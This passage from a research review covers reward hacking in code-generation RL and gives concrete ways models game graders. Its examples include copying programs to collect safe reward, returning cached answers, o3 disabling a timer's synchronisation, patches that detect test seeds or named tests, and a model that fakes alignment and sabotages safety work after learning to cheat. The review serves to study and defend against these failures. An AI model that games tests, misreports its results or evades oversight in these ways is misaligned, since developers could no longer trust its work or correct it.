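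Much of the gain in speed came from refining code without changing the underlying algorithm. A language model classified the cases in which the new model's code ran faster than the standard model's. It attributed 47% to faster reading of input or writing of output and 34% to small savings, such as avoiding unnecessary intermediate data. The new model's running time had a better growth rate in 13% of the classified comparisons, and the figure for the best human solutions was 22%. A speed reward therefore does not ensure that the policy learns better algorithms.

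The trained models also tended to leave out wrappers that some test software needs to call a program, because the wrappers added running time and the training reward did not require them.

The experiment rewarded and measured speed, so it provides only indirect evidence about hardcoding. Adding the new tests to ordinary training raised correctness from 43.5% to 46.9%, as one would expect if the tests stopped some wrong programs from earning rewards.

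### Simulated clocks and predicted complexity

In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) timed programs with gem5 instead of a real clock. Gem5 simulates a processor and reports how long a program would take on it, so other work on the machine cannot affect the result. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to speed up slow C++ contest programs. A wrong program earned a reward of 0, and a correct one earned its speedup, so doubling the speed earned 2.

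The reward had a gate and no timing noise, yet GRPO taught the policy to copy the original program, which is always correct and receives a reward of 1. More than 98% of the policy's programs passed the tests, but even the best of 1,024 attempts averaged 0.98 times the original speed.

Copying had a higher expected reward than rewriting. Before training, 2.1% of rollouts were correct and faster, 74.4% were wrong and the rest were correct but no faster. If the rest were all copies, successful rewrites would have needed an average speedup of about 36 for rewriting to match the expected reward for copying. Subtracting 1 from each correct program's reward would reduce the reward for copying to zero, but then only 2.1% of rollouts would have received a positive reward at first.

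TailRL, a method from Ramasubramanian and colleagues, instead gives extra weight to rare high rewards. It divides the credit for each part of the reward scale equally among the rollouts that reach it. If four rollouts earn 0, 1, 1 and 5, the last three share the credit from 0 to 1, and the fastest, which earned 5, gets all the credit from 1 to 5. The weights are therefore 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 4.33.

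With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts averaged 7.7 times the original speed, although fewer programs were correct. If the grader wrongly accepted a rare program with an enormous speedup, TailRL's weighting would strongly reinforce it, so this method needs an especially reliable grader.

Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-Code*, rely on predictions of how running time grows. One model, the planner, writes a plan, and another turns it into code. A predictor reads the task, the plan, the code and the code's structure, then chooses a complexity class such as linear or quadratic. The planner's time reward is

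time reward = confidence × (1 − cost)

where confidence is the probability the predictor gives to its chosen class, and cost is higher for slower classes. Dou and colleagues add this reward to the test score without a gate, so a wrong program that always returns 0 could earn nearly all of it. The predictor also reads the planner's own plan, so describing a fast method could raise the reward even if the code is slow.

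In the Meta study, GPT-OSS 120B read the code of two programs and picked the faster one 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a manual review, 94.8% of its judgements about whether the faster program had a better growth rate were right, but the review left out pairs on which the model had mostly failed to pick the faster program.

| Signal | Main advantage | How a program could fool it |
|---|---|---|
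| Measured time | Includes the real cost of built-in functions | Reuse saved answers, work quickly only on the timed inputs, or interfere with the clock |
| Simulated time | Removes noise from other work on the machine | Reuse saved answers, or suit only the timed inputs or the simulated processor |
| Predicted complexity | Needs no timing | Look efficient while hiding slow operations |

### How programs game timed tests

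A program can seem fast because it returns results saved from an earlier run, handles only the timed inputs well, or interferes with the clock.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an early case of interference. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead found and returned the answer the grader had already computed. The program also disabled the step that makes the clock wait for the chip to finish.

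METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its broad set of software tasks, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests this may be partly because models could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes the most hackable task, which is to make a fine-tuning script faster while keeping the weights it produces almost the same. A model can skip the training and copy the weights the grader compares against.

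GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up real software libraries, showed that many such hacks also pass correctness tests. Its developers built a detector in which GPT-5 compares each change with the tests and an expert's version, then votes several times on whether the change is a hack. The detector classed about 30% of attempts as hacks, including 18% that passed the correctness tests. Only 1–5% of attempts were hacks that passed these tests and also achieved at least 95% of the expert's speedup.

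One change in GSO sped up selecting rows from a dataset when the row numbers are consecutive. To save time, it checked only the first, middle and last numbers, so it treated [0, 1, 2, 7, 4] as [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] and returned the wrong rows. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, which almost never trigger this error, but an adversarial test would expose it.

Another change stored a mathematical function's outputs for all 65,536 possible inputs in one number format. The outputs were correct, and programmers often use such tables legitimately. GSO's developers objected that the change sped up only the case some tests used and bypassed the function's normal behaviour. The 30% figure therefore depends partly on how the detector distinguishes a hack from a narrow optimisation, though the developers checked hundreds of its classifications by hand.

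Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) checked agents' submissions to *SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 tasks on optimising programs for graphics chips, and flagged 14.5% for reward hacking. This rate is about half of GSO's, but it doesn't show that gaming has declined, because the tasks and detection methods differ and these agents could submit repeatedly.

These figures describe finished models, but *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack seen during reinforcement learning. In one, the policy's code called the existing library operation instead of a new program. In another, it defined a new program but never ran it. Both hacks can produce correct answers, so correctness tests may accept them.

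### Protecting the measurement

Multi-step SWE changes the input on every timed call, which makes saved results useless. Lin and colleagues use random inputs in several correctness checks, but for timing they copy the same input to a new place in memory before each run. A program then cannot recognise the input by its location, although it might still recognise the values. The researchers also have a language model review the code for this kind of caching. New values give stronger protection than a new location if the grader can compute the correct outputs for them.

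The timer should run where the program being tested cannot change it. Lin and colleagues' grader checks before and after each run that the program has not replaced the timing functions. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a stricter setup, with separate processes for the timing and the accuracy check. It also times the complete AI system that uses the program, not just the program. Later steps in that system use the program's output across thousands of calls, so a program that returns saved or unfinished results soon makes the system's answers wrong.

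The grader also needs to check the answers from the timed runs after timing ends. Otherwise, a program could skip the work in runs that are scored only on speed.

Finally, a grader can look for impossible speeds. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each task:

minimum time = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

NVIDIA's B200 chip reads 8 terabytes a second from its main memory, so a task that has to read 8 gigabytes from it takes at least a millisecond. A program that appears to finish in a tenth of a millisecond has probably skipped work or done some that the timer didn't measure. But the calculated limit depends only on the size of the data, and a legitimate program may save time by exploiting patterns in the values. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to investigate both the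 program and the limit.

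## What stronger tests still miss, and what that does to training

A grader gives the same reward to a correct program and to a wrong one that passes every test, so its results cannot show how often it rewards wrong programs. Auditors need a second standard to measure this, and they usually compare the passing program's behaviour with the reference solution's on inputs that the tests leave out.

### Running a passing patch beside the gold patch

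*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Shreshth Rajan, revised November 2026) applies this method to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench screened by professional developers.

1. A language model, the attacker, reads the reported issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It writes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the issue.
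2. The benchmark's own grader runs the patches in which the attacker has most confidence.
3. The audit discards any passing patch that matches the gold patch apart from spacing, comments and similar trivia.
4. A second model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the issue describes. The script runs on both patches. If any result differs, the task counts as hackable.

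The first version of the paper lacked the last two steps and reported that 28.6% of the tasks were hackable, but on three of those 14 tasks the attacker had passed only by submitting the real fix. When Rajan later hid the gold patch from a newer attacker, 31% of its passing "exploits" were still the gold patch. When a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one.

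With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. One of its patches checked which functions were running and applied the required change only inside two named tests. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% of tasks were hackable over three runs. The tasks, tests and prompt were the same, so the whole increase came from the change of attacker. Hiding the gold patch from Sonnet 5.5 lowered the share of hackable tasks to 32.0%.

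A hackability rate is therefore of little use for judging the tests unless it is reported with the attacker used. It is a lower bound on the share of tasks whose tests can be gamed, and it rises with the attacker's skill, number of attempts and access to information. A policy in training has less information than this attacker, because it never sees the gold patch, but it makes far more attempts.

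A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch may still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

### What the tests had already rewarded

Rajan ran the same comparison on the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers fine-tuned it only on recorded agent runs whose patches passed the tests, so the tests functioned as a reward.

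Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the correct fixes, leaving out patches that matched the fix word for word. Of the 873, 60.7% behaved differently from the fix on at least one input, and 19.4% (169 patches) did so on a case the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873) and 91 to have harmless differences, such as a change in ordering. It could not decide about the other 18. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more as wrong, so the share of wrong fixes ranges from 6.4%, counting patches both models judged wrong, to 10.5%, counting patches either did. No person labelled any of these cases, so a mistake both models made would go unnoticed.

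Some of the wrong fixes were clearly test gaming, such as a patch that checked for the random seeds used in the tests and looked up the answers in a built-in table. Others could be ordinary mistakes, such as a patch that loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. The same procedure found wrong fixes in 5.4% of the patches compared from a second public training set and 2.3% of those from a third.

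Repairing the tests proved harder than finding the holes. Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the gold patch (the 61.9% mentioned earlier). One of them required the `escape()` function to decode special characters, which it is meant to encode. Another model judged whether each test blocked its exploit. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, only 31 were right. The model judged seven hackable tasks to be repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

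Better checking solves most of this problem. Rajan's later pipeline accepts a test only if the correct fix passes it and the wrong fix fails it. It produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data.

### A much higher estimate

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, audited 4,487 runs by recent models that had passed their benchmark's tests. For each run, an agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for ones the program may violate, and writes tests for them. The reference solution must pass each new test. A second agent then checks each test against the description alone and discards it if it requires something that is not in the description. A run counts as refuted if it fails any remaining test.

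| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% |

In one refuted run, the task called for compressed data smaller than an earlier version, but the tests checked only its length. The program cut off the end of the file, which made it shorter but unreadable.

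DeepSWE's developers wrote its tasks and tests from scratch to avoid weak tests, so 43.5% is surprising. Rajan's audit of the same benchmark confirmed only 12 wrong programs among 1,344 passing ones, or 0.9%. Differences in the models and runs are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The two audits may disagree more about what counts as wrong than about how the programs behave. In Rajan's sample, 542 programs (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to Yao and colleagues' 43.5%. Two model reviewers then both called 47 of them wrong, and a stricter review of those 47 confirmed 12, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Yao and colleagues count a program as wrong if it fails a single test that one reviewer accepts. Their rule is also sensitive to small changes. When they reused each confirmed test on other runs of the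 same task to save money, the number of refuted runs on three benchmarks rose from 1,265 to 1,863, and the full audit confirmed only about half of those.

The true figure for DeepSWE is probably between 0.9% and 43.5%. Narrowing that range would take people who know the software and can say which differences matter.

### Why an average error rate looks reassuring

A simple argument suggests that errors like these should do little harm in training. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. Its true positive rate is 0.95 and its false positive rate, which is 1 minus the true negative rate, is 0.20. With a reward of 1 for passing, a correct program earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.20. The difference is

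J = true positive rate − false positive rate = 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the sign of J determines whether GRPO moves the policy towards correct or wrong programs. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of correct programs exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. If half of the policy's programs are correct, the flawed grader gives a σ of about 0.49 and a gap of 1.52, compared with 2 for a perfect grader. Training with the flawed grader still favours correct programs, but about three-quarters as strongly.

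In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, correct programs eventually take over whenever J is positive, and errors only slow this down. If J is zero the policy drifts, and if J is negative wrong programs take over. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with randomly flipped rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

The argument depends on every wrong program having the same chance of passing. But a false positive rate of 0.20 can also mean that one wrong program in five always passes and the others never do.

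| Wrong program | Average reward for a correct program | Average reward for this program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if errors are random | 0.95 | 0.20 | +0.75 |
| One that the tests always reject | 0.95 | 0 | +0.95 |
| One that the tests always accept | 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 |

The last two rows still average 0.75, because four-fifths of the wrong programs are in the middle row. But the program in the last row earns slightly more than a correct one, because the tests always accept it but occasionally reject correct programs.

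The average also gets worse during training, even though the tests stay the same. Suppose that out of 100 programs, 50 are correct, 40 are wrong and always fail, and 10 are wrong and always pass. Training gradually removes the 40. Every remaining wrong program passes, so the false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 1 and J falls from 0.75 to −0.05.

In Rad and colleagues' model, among programs that earn equal rewards, the one that the policy wrote most often at the start tends to crowd out the rest. If that program is wrong but always passes the tests, training should make it more common at the expense of correct solutions.

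### Random errors and systematic errors

Experiments with random errors support the view that training can tolerate imperfect tests. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and inverted all the test results for a random share of groups. Scores stayed within one point of normal training with up to 20% of groups inverted and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These figures come from a revised version of the paper and replace the 15% threshold that other papers quote. They are uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

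Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If a fraction p of groups is inverted, the average training signal is 1 − 2p times its normal strength. At 20%, it is 60% as strong and still points in the right direction. Inverting single rollouts did more damage. With 10% inverted, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 with no errors.

Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment on maths problems in which Qwen2.5-7B lost only about four points when 40% of questions had inverted rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

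Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a task came up, and they note that this does not represent persistent blind spots. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied persistent errors by planting faults in the grader for arithmetic problems, where the right answer is always known.

In one version, the grader accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. In another version, the grader accepted any answer that contained "python". The model began to write Python code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Very few answers contained the word at first, so the initial false positive rate was too low to reveal the problem.

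Grading faults that rejected correct answers did much less harm than faults that accepted wrong ones. When the grader rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format and then caught up.

A policy can learn to use a magic word because it earns reward on every problem. A blind spot in one task's test suite also persists, but exploiting it earns reward only on that task. Gupta and Joshi treat such errors as a separate category and conclude that they either gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. Much of the evidence for a limited effect comes from a single experiment.

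### The preregistered comparison on MBPP

Zhang trained models on the same 250 MBPP tasks with two rewards. One was for passing the original tests, and the other was for passing the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+ instead. Everything else was identical, with five runs of 400 steps for each reward. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses, the number of runs and the size of difference that would matter (1.5 points) before collecting the results. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang repeated it with two other model families.

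After training, Zhang tested the models on 292 new tasks and scored them all with the extra tests. The Qwen models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher than those trained on the weak tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The difference was also within the 1.5-point margin for the other two families. During training, however, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward. Judging progress by the training reward would therefore have suggested an improvement that did not appear on the new tasks.

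Zhang could predict where this extra reward would go. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang recorded what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The table shows how closely this share matched the false positives rewarded later, along with two other results.

| Model | Rank correlation with later false positives | Extra share of false positives on tasks with weak tests | False positives that were truly wrong |
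|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 62.8% |

The last column comes from an exploratory analysis, which Zhang planned less strictly than the main comparison. It covers all 2,821 programs in the Qwen runs that were rewarded but failed the extra tests. About half were wrong. The rest often failed because the extra tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the task did not allow. Zhang's first set of rules classified 69% of the programs as wrong, but that share fell as closer inspection ruled out more of them.

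False positives made up 8.8% of the rewarded programs in the Qwen runs, so truly wrong code received only about 4% of the rewards. A share that small would limit the damage if the wrong programs were spread evenly, but they were concentrated in certain tasks. In 12% to 14% of groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so training on those groups reinforced only false positives.

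The policy did not seem to get better at finding these holes. The share of false positives was near its final level from the first steps, and the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. A further preregistered test with 800 steps also found no growth, although for Llama it could easily have missed a moderate rise. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ones.

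The small held-out difference needs some caution because the training achieved little. The Qwen models improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by less than two on HumanEval+, so there was little improvement for weak tests to reduce. Zhang's limit for a negligible effect was 1.5 points, but a loss of that size would have been more than half of the improvement on MBPP. The models were also very small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks needed only a few lines of code.

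### Why better tests helped in other experiments

Benefits were larger in other training runs. Training with CodeContests+, HardTests or CodeHacker's attack inputs raised scores on contest problems by anywhere from less than one point to nearly eight. Renaming the trains in a logic puzzle stopped a model from learning shortcuts, and the Qwen Team's monitor raised the share of clean solutions by half. Chance may explain the smallest of these gains, but probably not all of the gains.

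**Task difficulty** is one likely reason. A wrong program that passes the tests gets its largest advantage when no other program in its group passes, which happens more often on hard tasks. Contest problems also have many slow positives, which small exercises like MBPP's rarely expose. The original CodeContests suites also rejected many correct programs, so replacing them fixed false negatives as well as false positives, while Zhang's comparison was mainly about false positives.

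**Model size** could make the problem better or worse. The other experiments used models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters. A more capable model can find holes that a small one would miss, as Sonnet 5.5 did in Rajan's audit. But it also writes fewer wrong programs by accident, which is probably why the additive speed reward harmed Chambon and colleagues' 7B model much more than their 32B one.

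**Length of training** looks less important. The shortcut in the logic puzzles took hold after about 250 steps, and Qwen3-4B learned to replace its tests within about 100. Zhang saw no growth over 800 steps. Longer runs with larger models might still give different results.

Whether the gaming is deliberate may matter mostly because deliberate tricks tend to work on many tasks. Like the magic words, replacing the test function or listing trains by name earns reward on every task of that kind, while an accidental bug is rewarded only on the task where it occurs.

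This would explain why accidental false positives had so little effect in Zhang's runs while planted loopholes came to dominate others. But these four factors vary together across the studies, so the results cannot separate their effects.

Recent models seem to have acquired general tricks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave them unseen problems from real software projects in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway. They searched the project's history for the fix, then the stored files behind that history, then the rest of the file system. Most of these attempts were on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments where such searches had worked. That is plausible, but tests of finished models cannot show where a habit came from.

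### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Learning to cheat on tests can also lead a model to misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real training environments, where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage work on AI safety. Ordinary safety training on conversations corrected its behaviour in conversations but not in agent tasks.

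Inoculation prompting, one of the remedies, presents cheating as acceptable during training. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends on the model treating its cheating as wrongdoing, and not just on the reward for a bad program.

If so, accidental false positives may be harmless in this respect. A program with the wrong starting value looks like an honest attempt, and nothing about it would teach a model to see itself as a rule-breaker. Zhang makes this point too, but it remains a hypothesis because the MBPP experiment did not measure behaviour outside coding. It is also of limited help to developers, because a weak test suite rewards both honest mistakes and deliberate cheats. The SWE-agent-LM data contained ordinary bugs as well as a lookup table keyed to the tests' random seeds.

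### What no test suite can settle

Tests can check only what somebody thought to ask for. One DeepSWE task requires the program to write its output to a file that the user names. The reference solution handles file names that contain a colon, but the description does not make clear that the program should. Yao and colleagues treat such cases as faults in the description and do not count them against the program.

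The reference solution can also be a poor guide to what the task's author wanted. In 15 of the differences that Rajan's reviewer judged harmless, the model's patch followed the written issue more closely than the official fix did. In two tasks from another training set, the tests covered only unrelated changes included with the fix, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn the full reward. Generating more tests from the same reference would not help in either case.

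*The Verification Horizon* argues that this problem has no complete solution. People often cannot say everything they expect of a program until they see one that violates an expectation, and nobody can list all such violations in advance. The Qwen Team wants a reward to be practical at training scale, faithful to what people want, and hard to exploit, and finds that most methods meet only two of these criteria. Unit tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they check little of what people want. Language model judges check more of it but are easier to exploit, and expert reviewers are too slow and expensive.

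The team also argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves. Either the policy learns to exploit the gap between what the tests check and what the developers intended, or it passes every test and the rewards stop distinguishing between its programs. Developers then have to strengthen the grader, and do so again as the policy continues to improve.

Many holes in tests seem to become visible only once a model has written a program that exploits them. When TestJack's agent wrote extra tests from the task, the existing tests and the reference alone, it caught only 13.4% of the runs that the full audit refuted on three benchmarks. After it had also examined a sample of real submissions, it caught 72.4%. One round of repair does not close them all. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and Sonnet 5.5 could still hack 23 of 100 tasks that Rajan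 sampled from the new version. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based grader without reference answers whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model it graded became stronger.

The claim that no fixed reward can last is still broader than the evidence. Zhang's weak suites did not become more exploitable over 800 steps, and a sound suite for an easy task may leave the policy nothing more to learn. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that developers should measure a grader's errors on the programs the policy is currently writing. Gupta and Joshi recommend doing this at the start and end of training.

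Zhang's data show that such checks can take little work and be worth repeating. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives. But the programs written during training exposed weak tests on 74 tasks that had passed the initial audit, mainly because the audit's 16 samples per task were too few to find them.
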